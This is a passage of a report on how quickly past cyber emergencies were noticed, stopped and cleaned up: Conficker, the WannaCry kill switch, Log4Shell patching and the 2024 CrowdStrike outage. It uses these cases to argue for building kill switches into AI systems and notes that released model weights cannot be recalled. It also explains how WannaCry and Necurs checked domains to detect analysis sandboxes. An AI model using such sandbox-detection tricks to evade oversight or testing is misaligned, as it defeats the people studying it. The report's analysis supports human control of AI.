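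However, legal power does not guarantee speed. NCSC Ireland's *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report* lists a 2016 operation in which German prosecutors and police in 30 countries seized or blocked more than 800,000 domain names. It also records that Microsoft and partners in 35 countries took down the Necurs botnet in 2020 after eight years of tracking and planning.

Conficker has faded slowly. About seven years after it appeared, the working group still counted more than 600,000 infected addresses, according to Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*. The latest estimate, from Bekker in July 2019, is up to 500,000 machines. The security firm Trend Micro counted 2.5 million infections over the whole of 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*, but that total doesn't show how many machines were infected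 at any one time.

A fall from seven million to 500,000 in just under ten years implies a half-life of about two and a half years. This estimate is rough because the counts use different methods, but it is far longer than the weeks Qualys measured for ordinary flaws. Much of the decline presumably came from people replacing old computers.

### The three times

Conficker was released on 20 or 21 November 2008 and was noticed one to two days later, on the 22nd, when Microsoft issued an alert. The people who could block its domain names were slower to get involved. Support Intelligence did not ask ICANN for help until 68 days after the worm was identified.

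How long it took to stop Conficker depends on which harm is counted. Counting from Microsoft's alert, the group first held all the domain names for variants A and B after 82 days and made its last known error after 115 days. The last known criminal use of the botnet ended after 162 days, when variant E removed itself. The worm kept spreading after that. Symantec estimated in May 2009 that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for the second time, and a decade after its release F-Secure found that it was still trying to infect millions of machines a year.

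The time to finish is more than ten years, since hundreds of thousands of machines may still have been infected in 2019.

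## Finding and holding the switch that stopped WannaCry in 2017

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands money for the key. On Friday 12 May 2017 it spread through Windows computers in at least 100 countries and forced some English hospitals to turn patients away. It got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack tool developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked about a month earlier. Unlike Conficker, it checked one fixed domain name. One man stopped the worm by registering that name, without knowing what this would do.

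### From the first infections to the kill switch

The earliest trace of the outbreak is a record of computers looking up the domain name. Lee, Mercer and colleagues, who worked for Cisco's Talos security team, date the first lookups to 07:24 UTC, or 8:24 a.m. in Britain. By about noon British time, people on Twitter were reporting attacks on Telefónica and other Spanish companies, according to Wetzel (2017), in *What Is WannaCry?*

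Marcus Hutchins was a 22-year-old British researcher who worked from home for the security company Kryptos Logic and had taken that week off. He published his account the day after the attack as MalwareTech (2017), in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*. At about 10 a.m. on the day of the attack, he checked a British platform for sharing news of threats and saw nothing unusual. When he got home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m., the platform was full of reports from hospitals. Ransomware in one hospital would not have surprised him, but so many cases at once suggested a program that could spread without anyone opening an infected email.

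Another researcher, known as Kafeine, helped Hutchins get a sample. Hutchins ran it on a test machine, saw it try to contact an unregistered domain, and registered the domain. He doesn't say exactly when he registered it. The time usually given is 15:03 UTC, or 4:03 p.m. in Britain, which fits the rest of his account, and the registration record confirms the date.

Hutchins still did not know that he had stopped the worm. He had pointed the domain at his company's sinkhole to count the victims, and the traffic was close to overloading the servers. An analyst at Talos asked him for his sample and could not get it to run, but Hutchins was too busy to find out why. At about 6:23 p.m. he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to new domains, as Conficker had. Five minutes later the colleague told him that registering the domain had triggered the encryption.

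This was wrong, but it took a while to establish that. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that Hutchins and his colleague Jamie Hankins spent about 45 minutes on a short piece of code, unsure whether to take the domain down again. Hankins said the code was not complicated but the stress made it very hard to think. Meanwhile, Darien Huss of the security firm Proofpoint tweeted that the worm no longer ran now that someone held the domain. To settle the question, Hutchins ran the sample, and nothing happened. He then stopped his test machine from reaching the domain and ran the sample again, and it encrypted his files.

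| British time, 12 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:24 a.m. | First recorded lookups of the domain |
| About noon | Reports appear on Twitter |
| 1:06 p.m. | NHS England's emergency team hears of the attack |
| About 2:30 p.m. | Hutchins gets home and sees the reports |
| 4:00 p.m. | NHS England declares a major incident |
| About 4:03 p.m. | Hutchins registers the domain |
| About 6:23 p.m. | Hutchins asks a colleague to check the code |
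| 6:45 p.m. | NHS England decides that it will lead the health service's response |
| Soon after 7 p.m. | Hutchins and Hankins understand that the worm has stopped |

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by the UK's public spending watchdog, dates the kill switch's activation to the evening. The switch had started to work about three hours earlier, but researchers did not understand it until then.

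### What the check did and did not do

Each new copy of the worm first tried to load a web page from the domain. If the attempt failed, the copy encrypted the computer's files and attacked other machines. If it succeeded, the copy quit. Every attempt failed while nobody owned the domain. Once Hutchins owned it, any machine that could reach his server was safe from encryption.

Some machines that already had the worm kept attacking others after Hutchins registered the domain. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) explains that an infected machine attacked others for up to 24 hours and contacted the domain again only when it restarted. Any copies it sent out in the meantime quit on arrival. This is probably why lookups of the domain kept rising until about two hours after the registration.

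The kill switch did not help people who had already lost their files, and it left the Windows flaw open, so the worm could break into the same unpatched machine repeatedly. eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which credited the switch with preventing over 100,000 potential infections but warned that it would "not remediate infections that have already occurred".

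Kryptos Logic's estimate is much higher, at 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections made harmless in about two weeks. That figure counts some machines many times, so it isn't the number of computers saved. The company estimates that the worm reached 2 to 3 million machines without encrypting them, compared with a few hundred thousand that it did encrypt. These figures are rough, since a whole office can share one internet address, and Kryptos Logic had an interest in showing how much its work had achieved.

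The switch also failed on some corporate networks. Many companies route web traffic through an intermediate server called a proxy, which WannaCry was not written to use. A copy behind a proxy tried to connect directly, failed, and then encrypted the machine as if nobody had registered the domain. Ullrich (2017), in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary*, advised companies to make the domain reachable without a proxy or to set up an internal web server that answered in its place.

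Ullrich also warned them not to block the domain, although many security teams would normally block an address they found in a malicious program. Kryptos Logic suspected that some internet providers and firewall operators had done so. One reader commented under Ullrich's post that the Dutch provider XS4ALL had cut off their connection just because their browser had looked up the domain. Cutting off a customer who actually had the worm would have prevented it from reaching the kill switch. Hospitals that disconnected from the internet as a precaution took a similar risk if the worm was already on their networks.

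### How much of it was luck

Registering the domain was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand like it in the previous year to count infected machines, help warn their owners and look for ways to disable the malware. Kryptos Logic disliked the popular story of an accidental hero and insisted that "this was no accident". Grooten (2017) argues in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* that the practice was so common that someone else would have registered the domain if Hutchins had not.

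Grooten is probably right, but the timing still mattered. The domain stayed unclaimed for about four hours after the first public reports, so the next researcher might have taken much longer than Hutchins. Hutchins might have claimed it sooner if he hadn't been at lunch.

It was luck that Hutchins's quick work stopped WannaCry. If the malware had not contained the check, the same work would have given him a live map of the outbreak but no way to end it.

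Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. One theory is that the group wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of control. Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often study malicious programs in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for domains that don't exist. If a domain that nobody owns appears to answer, the program is probably in a sandbox and can quit before anyone sees what it does. The malware Necurs tried five random domains and quit if all of them led to the same address. WannaCry checked one fixed domain, so registering it made every copy behave as if it were in a sandbox.

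Grooten finds neither theory satisfying, because WannaCry's authors should have known that a researcher would soon register the domain, and there were better ways to do either job. But his objection assumes they were competent. They collected the ransoms through only a handful of Bitcoin addresses, which made it hard to tell which victims had paid, and Wetzel concluded that they lacked the skill to protect their program from analysis. Hutchins's theory therefore seems more likely. After US authorities arrested Hutchins in August 2017 over unrelated malware, some people suggested that he had planted the switch himself. Grooten, who knows him, dismisses this, and there is no evidence for it.

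Whatever the reason for WannaCry's check, defenders cannot count on finding another like it. This is an argument for deliberately building kill switches into AI systems.

### Keeping the domain online

If the domain had stopped responding, new copies of WannaCry would have encrypted files again. Hutchins and Hankins, working from their homes, therefore had to keep a web server running continuously while strangers tried to knock it offline.

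The first big attack came at about 8 a.m. on Saturday from Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices that had disrupted Netflix and other major websites the year before. The two researchers had been tracking Mirai publicly, and Hankins thought its operators resented being tracked. The botnet flooded the domain with junk traffic, but the sinkhole stayed online by automatically adding rented servers to absorb it. More floods followed. French police also seized two of the servers, apparently because they believed the domain was helping the worm to spread.

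On Saturday evening Hankins explained to Salim Neino, Kryptos Logic's chief executive, that machines would become infected if the sinkhole failed. When Neino asked who was watching it, Hankins replied, "The entire world," though in practice it was mostly Hankins and Hutchins. Hutchins went more than 30 hours without sleep, then woke on Sunday to find his face in the newspapers and reporters outside his house. Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days.

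Several companies offered to take over the domain, but the researchers suspected some of them of wanting the publicity. Hutchins also feared that handing it over would make it harder to identify and warn victims. The researchers eventually turned to people they knew at Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic and whose chief executive had already approved free help. The handover was complete just after midnight on Tuesday 16 May, after about 80 hours in which much of the world's protection against WannaCry had depended on two exhausted people and their employer's servers.

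According to TechCrunch, the switch had not failed once by July 2019. People who thought the domain was spreading the worm were still sending Cloudflare a handful of takedown requests each year.

### The variants of the following days

Hutchins warned on Saturday that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again. On Sunday 14 May two altered versions appeared. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, described them in *WannaCry — New Variants Detected!* (msuiche, 2017). One checked a new domain that differed from the first by two letters. The security company Kaspersky had first seen this version on a customer's machine in Russia at 01:53 GMT. Once Suiche had a sample, he found the new domain in less than a minute and registered it immediately. Soon afterwards he counted about 10,000 machines in 76 countries that the registration had stopped from spreading the worm.

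In the other version, someone had edited the finished program to skip the check, but the part that encrypted files was damaged, so this version could only spread. Accounts differ on whether it actually spread. Kaspersky told Suiche that none of its customers had encountered it, while Wetzel heard from other researchers that it was spreading throughout the weekend.

On Monday a third domain appeared. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered it and was soon receiving one connection per second. Kryptos Logic says that these later versions hardly spread, partly because researchers took over the new domains quickly and partly because many organisations had begun to protect their networks. The defenders were also lucky, because whoever changed the domain name could as easily have removed the check and kept the encryption working, and registering another domain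 would then have achieved nothing.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The emergency on 12 May lasted less than eight hours, but Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw 59 days earlier, on 14 March. NHS Digital, which ran the national computer systems of England's National Health Service (NHS), sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install the patch.

The National Audit Office found that nobody had a formal way of checking whether they did. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed, but it could not order them to fix anything. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows, and most of the affected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Some scanners and other medical equipment contained the much older Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer routinely patched,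 and hospitals could protect those only by isolating them from the network. Better firewall settings would have kept WannaCry out even without the patch.

The Department of Health had written a plan for a cyberattack but never tested it locally. Hospital staff reported the attack to NHS England, NHS Digital and the police. As with the Morris worm, some sites shut down their email as a precaution and couldn't receive advice that way, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. NHS England's IT team had nobody on call, though people came in voluntarily. NHS England decided to lead the response at 6:45 p.m., more than two and a half hours after the kill switch began working.

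The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts and 595 GP practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption without being infected, some because they had shut down their own systems before any central advice arrived. Five hospitals diverted ambulances, and NHS England estimated that the NHS cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The damage would have been greater without the switch. NHS England and NHS Digital later found 21 more trusts whose systems had contacted the domain but had not locked anyone out, although some of that traffic may have come from security staff testing the domain.

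That Friday, NHS England's emergency team told every provider to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or dealt with an infection. The NHS had lacked such a check for eight weeks, and neither of the spring alerts had been backed by any means of demanding an answer by a deadline. By Sunday evening, 44% of GP practices had applied the necessary patches, so the health service could evidently move quickly once someone made that demand.

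### The three times

Hutchins noticed the outbreak about six hours after the first recorded lookups. The first public reports came sooner, about three and a half hours after those lookups.

He then took roughly an hour and a half to stop the worm, or four hours counting from those first reports. The worm spread for seven hours and 39 minutes before the switch began to work. The researchers took about three more hours to realise that they must not turn the switch off.

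NHS England ended its emergency response after a week, at 5:30 p.m. on 19 May, but the worldwide clean-up took more than two years, and the domain had to stay online throughout. Eleven months after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic's *Introducing Telltale and Addressing the Lingering Wannacry Threat* (2018) was still advising organisations to search for dormant infections. In August 2018 a variant reached about 10,000 machines at the chipmaker TSMC, which had to close several factories temporarily. Hankins told TechCrunch that the switch prevented about 60 million attempts to encrypt a computer in June 2019 alone, many of them presumably on the same machines.

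## Getting a fix onto every affected system after Log4Shell

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of software products use to record their activity. It let attackers take over a server by sending it a short piece of text. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, and the volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix the next day. Log4Shell had no kill switch like WannaCry's, so the owners of affected systems had to find and replace every copy of Log4j, often after waiting for a supplier's update. Almost five years later, some owners still have not replaced every copy.

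### From the private report to the fourth release

Log4j treated some text it recorded as an instruction to look something up on another server, and could run code that the server sent back. So attackers only had to get the right line into a program's logs, for example by typing it into a login form. A member of the public had contributed the lookup feature in July 2013.

The fullest account of the response is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up this board of officials and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents, and Log4Shell was its first case. These are the main dates:

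| Date in 2021 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j | 0 |
| 29 November | Apache's developers start reviewing a fix, in public | 5 |
| 1 December | Someone uses the flaw for the first known time, probably as a test | 7 |
| 5 December | The developers add the fix to Log4j's public code | 11 |
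| 6 December | They post a test version | 12 |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, describes the flaw on WeChat | 15 |
| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0 | 16 |
| 14 December | Version 2.16.0 fixes a second flaw | 20 |
| 17 December | The cybersecurity agency CISA gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaws | 23 |
| 18 December | Version 2.17.0 fixes a third flaw | 24 |
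| 28 December | Version 2.17.1 fixes a fourth flaw | 34 |

Apache had decided that it could not keep the flaw secret while it worked on a fix, because too many organisations used Log4j. Its developers wrote the fix in the open, as volunteer projects usually do, but published no warning. For ten days, anyone who read the proposed changes could identify the flaw, while most system owners did not know it existed. BoundaryX may have found it this way, since its post analysed the test version of 6 December. The board could not confirm this because the company did not reply to its questions. The board now advises developers to assume that a public code change reveals the flaw, and to publish a warning at the same time.

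Attackers and researchers reacted much faster than the owners of affected systems could. One technology company saw a surge of scanning for the flaw less than two hours after it became public, and five days later Cloudflare was recording 400 exploit attempts per second.

The publicity also led researchers to examine the rest of Log4j, where they found the other flaws. An owner who followed every release had to update four times in 19 days. Federal agencies got a new version the day after CISA's order and another before the order's deadline.

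Instructions for stopping the Morris worm reached administrators too slowly in 1988, but during Log4Shell in 2021 administrators got more advice than they could read. It came from Twitter, suppliers, journalists and several governments, and some of it was soon out of date. To help, CISA published a website of vetted guidance and a public list of affected products on 13 December. Many security teams still couldn't tell whether the scans hitting their servers came from attackers or researchers.

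Chinese law may make early private warnings rarer. It requires companies to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days, and Alibaba told the ministry about Log4Shell only on 13 December. Several news outlets reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company. The board could not verify the reason for the suspension, but it worried that such penalties would deter researchers from warning foreign developers, and that the Chinese government could exploit the flaws reported to it before anyone had fixed them.

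### Why the fix took so long to arrive

Apache did not know who used Log4j. Anyone could download it without registering and build it into a product, and the buyers of that product might build it into something else. The Conficker volunteers had struggled to reach 110 registries, but they had a list of them. Apache could only publish a new version and rely on people to notice it.

Google (2021) examined Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that developers combine into programs. More than 80% of the affected packages used Log4j only through one or more other packages, and in most cases it was five levels down. A fix normally moves up a chain of packages one level at a time. If five maintainers each take a week to release an update, the fix takes five weeks to reach the top, and a single abandoned package can block it.

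Java's conventions also slowed the fix. A Java package usually names the exact version of each component it needs, so somebody has to edit the version number before the package will use a fixed component. JavaScript packages in the npm registry often accept any newer compatible version, so they pick up fixes, along with any new faults, the next time a developer builds the program.

Google first counted 35,863 affected packages and found that 13% had a fixed version in less than a week. It later cut the total to about 17,000 because one of the two Log4j components it had counted was unaffected. By 19 December, 25% of those packages had a fixed version. That was quick for Java packages, since developers had fixed only 48% of those affected by earlier critical flaws. But Google counted packages with a fix available, and someone still had to install the fix on each system.

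Businesses also had to wait for commercial suppliers to release patches, and some suppliers had stopped supporting the product. Qualys (2022) found that more than half of its customers' application installations containing Log4j were past the end of support, so they would probably never get a patch. When a patch did arrive, staff had to check that it would not break anything. Wiz's *Log4Shell 10 days later* (2021) mentions virtual machines that nobody had touched for years, where just getting access and testing the patch could take weeks.

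Owners had to find Log4j before they could fix it. A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a product, would in theory have let them do this in minutes. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported using one to find the flaw. The lists described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers, so software could not search them reliably. Many organisations relied instead on scanners, which could miss copies packed inside other programs. While the flaw was still new, Tenable's *One in 10 Assets Assessed Are Vulnerable to Log4Shell* reported that 30% of organisations had not begun looking for it.

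Owners who were unable to patch could delete the faulty file from Log4j, stop the server from making outgoing connections, filter out suspicious requests or take the machine off the network. These steps did not depend on a supplier, so they were often the fastest way to contain the problem. They were also easy to get wrong, and the board wants organisations to use them sparingly. Qualys thinks patching slowed after the first month because owners with a workaround had less reason to install the patch.

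Few people had the authority to make organisations act faster. CISA's order covered only civilian federal agencies. On 4 January the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, threatened legal action against companies that failed to take reasonable steps. The board heard anecdotal reports that this prompted a lot of work. One federal department spent 33,000 staff hours on Log4Shell, roughly what 16 people work in a year. In many organisations the effort lasted weeks or months and delayed other urgent work, including fixes for other flaws.

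### How quickly owners patched

Three security companies measured patching among their customers, but each counted something different. Wiz, working with the consultancy EY, averaged the share of cloud systems that each organisation had patched, across more than 200 business environments. Qualys counted the individual copies of Log4j that its scans found. Tenable (2022) reported what percentage of all the devices and programs it had tested, from laptops to web applications, were vulnerable.

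| Source | When | Result | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Day 6 | 70% of vulnerable systems unpatched | 12 days |
| Wiz | Day 10 | 55% of vulnerable systems unpatched | 12 days |
| Qualys | After more than two months | 30% of copies still vulnerable | More than 34 days |
| Tenable | December 2021 to October 2022 | Vulnerable share of everything tested fell from 10% to 2.5% | About 5 months |

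Solving 0.70 = 2^(−6/*h*) gives a half-life *h* of 11.7 days for Wiz's data. The figure for day 10 gives 11.6, so patching was steady at first. If it had continued at that rate, less than 3% of systems would have been unpatched after two months. Qualys found 30%, about ten times as many. Part of the gap arises because the two companies had different customers and measured different things. Qualys also did not allow for workarounds, which protected some of its 30%. But patching slowed in Qualys's own data too, and Tenable's half-life is longer still.

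Removing the flaw took so long partly because it kept coming back. Tenable found that 29% of the assets vulnerable in October 2022 had earlier been free of it. Its security chief attributed this to organisations adding new systems that contained old copies of Log4j. By then, only 28% of organisations had completely removed the flaw, up from 14% in May. Among government bodies the figure was 30%, though this includes many that CISA's order did not cover. Tenable's headline claim that the other 72% of organisations "remain vulnerable" is hard to reconcile with its finding that 53% were vulnerable during the study, so its counts of organisations deserve less trust than its counts of assets.

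Qualys also reports that fixing a system took an average of 17 days after detection, or 12 days if attackers could exploit it remotely. These averages, like the 9-day median for flaws in 2025, presumably leave out unfixed systems. All three companies sell tools for finding flaws and gain from publicising the problem, but businesses that pay for such tools probably patch faster than those that don't.

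The most recent figures are for downloads. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025 from Maven Central, which the company runs. About 13% of those downloads, or 40 million, were of vulnerable versions. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* puts the number of vulnerable downloads that year at 42 million. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the vulnerable share ranged from 8% to 29%.

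That is an improvement on early 2022, when HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022) reported a share of 41%. Cloud Wars reported that the share was still one in four a year after the disclosure, so it took roughly another two and a half years to halve.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of exposed systems. An automated process may download the same file every time it builds a program, and some downloads come from researchers who want a vulnerable copy to test. But any download could also put the flaw into a new product. Apache can't recall the old versions, just as an AI developer can't recall model weights that others have downloaded.

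### How much harm attackers did

By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure using Log4Shell. It had expected serious damage and was somewhat surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted. US intelligence agencies told the board that their analysis did not contradict its account.

The board also said it could have missed attacks, because many organisations did not record whether an intruder had exploited Log4j, and most did not have to report it if they did. There was also no central register of break-ins.

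This gap matters more for spying than for disruptive attacks. If someone had used Log4Shell to shut down a power grid or a chain of hospitals, millions of people would have noticed, so the board's finding is good evidence that no such attack had happened by mid-2022. It is much weaker evidence about spying. Mandiant found that the median time to notice an espionage intrusion in 2025 was 122 days, which suggests that some of the spies who got in during the winter of 2021–22 could still have been undetected when the board finished its work.

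Later cases support this reading. IBM describes a CISA alert about Iranian attackers who used Log4Shell to break into an unpatched server. They installed cryptocurrency-mining software, then reached the machine that managed logins for the network and stole credentials. IBM also lists Log4j first among the flaws that Chinese state hackers had used since 2020.

Attacks using Log4Shell have not ended. In October 2026, *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026) linked the flaw to a break-in at servers holding 6.8 million documents. The intruder knew how the database was organised and looked through its contents, though investigators had found no sign of mass copying.

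### What became of the board

The Cyber Safety Review Board no longer exists. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in a memo citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hacked nine American telecommunications companies, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In May 2025 a group of senators wrote to the department asking it to bring the board back (Office of Senator Warner, 2025).

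Congress is now considering replacements that would also cover AI. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to set up a five-member board that would investigate break-ins by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The new board could subpoena witnesses, while the old one depended on voluntary cooperation. American companies mostly cooperated with the old board, but BoundaryX did not, and neither did the Chinese government on the question of sanctions. In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

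Either board would work after an emergency, so it could not shorten the response to that one. It would be useful because it could establish how long each step took and why. Few other bodies have the access to do that, and companies have reasons to leave embarrassing details out of their own accounts.

### Whether later emergencies moved faster

There is little sign that owners patch faster now than they did during Log4Shell. In Qualys's 2025 data, about two thirds of known-exploited flaws were still open after a week, much the same as Wiz found for Log4Shell after six days. The comparison is rough. Log4Shell was an exceptional emergency in which people worked through weekends and holidays, so if owners now fix ordinary dangerous flaws at about the same speed, routine patching may have improved somewhat.

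A closer parallel came in November 2026 with Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK, the free version of Java, which many programs run on. The flaw is in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as text. Details leaked before the agreed publication date, so, as with Log4j, attackers could start work before defenders were ready. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, notes that the same research firm, Calif, had a similar leak a month earlier with a flaw in the programming language PHP, whose developers had to rush out their release.

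By 19 November several security companies were seeing attempts to exploit Java4Shell, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that Cisco, Red Hat and other suppliers were still working on fixes. Their customers therefore faced the same wait as in 2021. The lack of confirmed successful attacks may have more to do with the flaw than with the defenders. Zorz (2026) explains in *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* that exploiting it is tricky and depends on the server having particular processors.

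Finding the affected copies was still difficult, even though Log4Shell had led governments to require software bills of materials (SBOMs) for some software. On 25 November, Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) was showing owners how to trace the flaw from a packaged program to the machine running it, and where scanners can no longer trace it. It is too early to tell how long the last systems will take to patch.

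### The three times

Most owners of affected systems first heard of Log4Shell on 9 or 10 December 2021, eight or nine days after its earliest known use. If that use was only a test, as seems likely, the attacks began on 9 December and defenders noticed them within hours. By then Apache had known for 15 days about the flaw, which had existed for more than eight years.

Apache released its first fix one day after the disclosure and its last correction 18 days after that. Owners in Wiz's sample took about 12 days to patch half of their vulnerable cloud systems. We can't give a worldwide time to stop, because attackers were apparently still using the flaw in October 2026.

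After almost five years, some affected systems still have not been fixed. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "a decade or longer", or until at least the early 2030s.

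## Withdrawing a faulty update and repairing the damage in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million of them. CrowdStrike ran the system that distributed its updates, so it could stop sending the faulty one without its customers' help, whereas the developers of Log4j had depended on thousands of owners to install their fix. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Recovery took about a week and a half, because crashed machines generally couldn't download the correction and people had to repair many of them by hand.

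### From release to recovery

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's machines to watch for attacks. The times of the release and the withdrawal come from CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed Windows machines that had version 7.11 or later of the sensor and were online between those times. Macs, Linux machines and computers that came online after the withdrawal were not affected.

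| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the update | – |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it | 0 |
| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online | 5 days 19 hours |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% are online | 10 days 19 hours |

The last two times correspond to 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 and 29 July.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute over the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the update. By comparison, the Code Red worm took fourteen hours to infect 360,000 machines. Most of the crashes probably happened early, since CrowdStrike designed this kind of update to arrive quickly. Withdrawing it after 39 minutes might therefore have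 saved far fewer than half of the machines.

The recovery percentages compare the number of sensors online with the number before the update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) notes that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the measure cannot distinguish 99% recovery from full recovery. The percentages also cover all Windows machines with Falcon, including those that never crashed. If half had crashed, for example, 3% of all sensors being offline would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were still down.

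Even so, the repair was faster than for Log4Shell. The missing share fell from just under 3% to about 1% in five days, which implies a half-life of roughly three days, compared with 12 days for the cloud systems that Wiz measured in 2021. The most likely reason is that a computer with a vulnerable copy of Log4j keeps working, so its owner can put off the repair, whereas the CrowdStrike fault stopped computers such as those at check-in desks from starting.

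### A list with one value too few

Part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can block malicious programs before they do damage, but a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer. The rules the sensor uses to recognise attacks arrive separately, as data files.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch for almost five months, because the tests and the first rules of this type all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

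One of the two rules that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a specific value in that field. When the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it accessed invalid memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the rule because it checked it against the definition, which had 21 values, rather than the 20 values the sensor supplied.

### Why it reached every customer at once

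In a staged release, a company sends a change to a few machines first, watches for trouble and then gradually sends it to the rest. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor this way, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the rule files, so customers who had kept an older sensor still received the faulty rule at the same time as everyone else.

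The rule files also got less testing. CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule heavily in March, and then relied on the automatic checker and on earlier rules having caused no trouble.

CrowdStrike treated the rules differently because they have to keep up with new kinds of attack. This is a fair argument when an attack is spreading, since customers who got the update last would be unprotected for longer. But the update of 19 July was a routine one meant to gather data on possible new techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done very little harm. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the machines and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

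However, a staged release works only if the first machines run the faulty part. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) compares the CrowdStrike outage with one at Google Cloud in June 2025. Google had released new code region by region without trouble, because the faulty part did nothing until a certain kind of policy change triggered it. When that change came, services failed worldwide. CrowdStrike's sensor had also passed through a staged release, because its fault had no effect until a later rule exposed it. Companies therefore need to stage changes to data and settings as well as to code.

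Google recovered much faster. It had prepared a way to roll the change back, which it called a "red button". Recovery began in under an hour, and the incident was over within a few hours. Google owned the failing servers and could still send them commands, whereas the machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage belonged to customers and could no longer receive commands.

### Repairing machines by hand

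Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but those that already had the faulty file could crash again each time they restarted. The sensor loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. It was therefore liable to read the faulty file and crash Windows before it could download the corrected one.

The standard remedy was to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* explains that each device had to be restarted manually. Each repair was simple, but if it took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people.

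Disk encryption slowed the repair. Many companies protect their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that can require a 48-digit recovery key before anyone can change files in safe mode. Staff had to look up each machine's key, and if a company kept its keys on a Windows server that had also crashed, it had to repair that server first. A possible workaround emerged within days, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

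Microsoft, whose software was not at fault, sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published repair scripts. It also worked with CrowdStrike on a faster way to repair machines in its own cloud, and exchanged information with Amazon and Google, its main cloud competitors.

Unlike in 1988, the repair instructions reached people quickly. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that supports American state and local governments, emailed its members repair steps on the first morning and held a webinar with CrowdStrike staff. But the members still had to carry out the steps. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* dates the start of an automated recovery for affected systems to 23 July, four days into the outage. The automated recovery presumably helped only machines that stayed up long enough to connect.

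### Hours for some organisations and days for others

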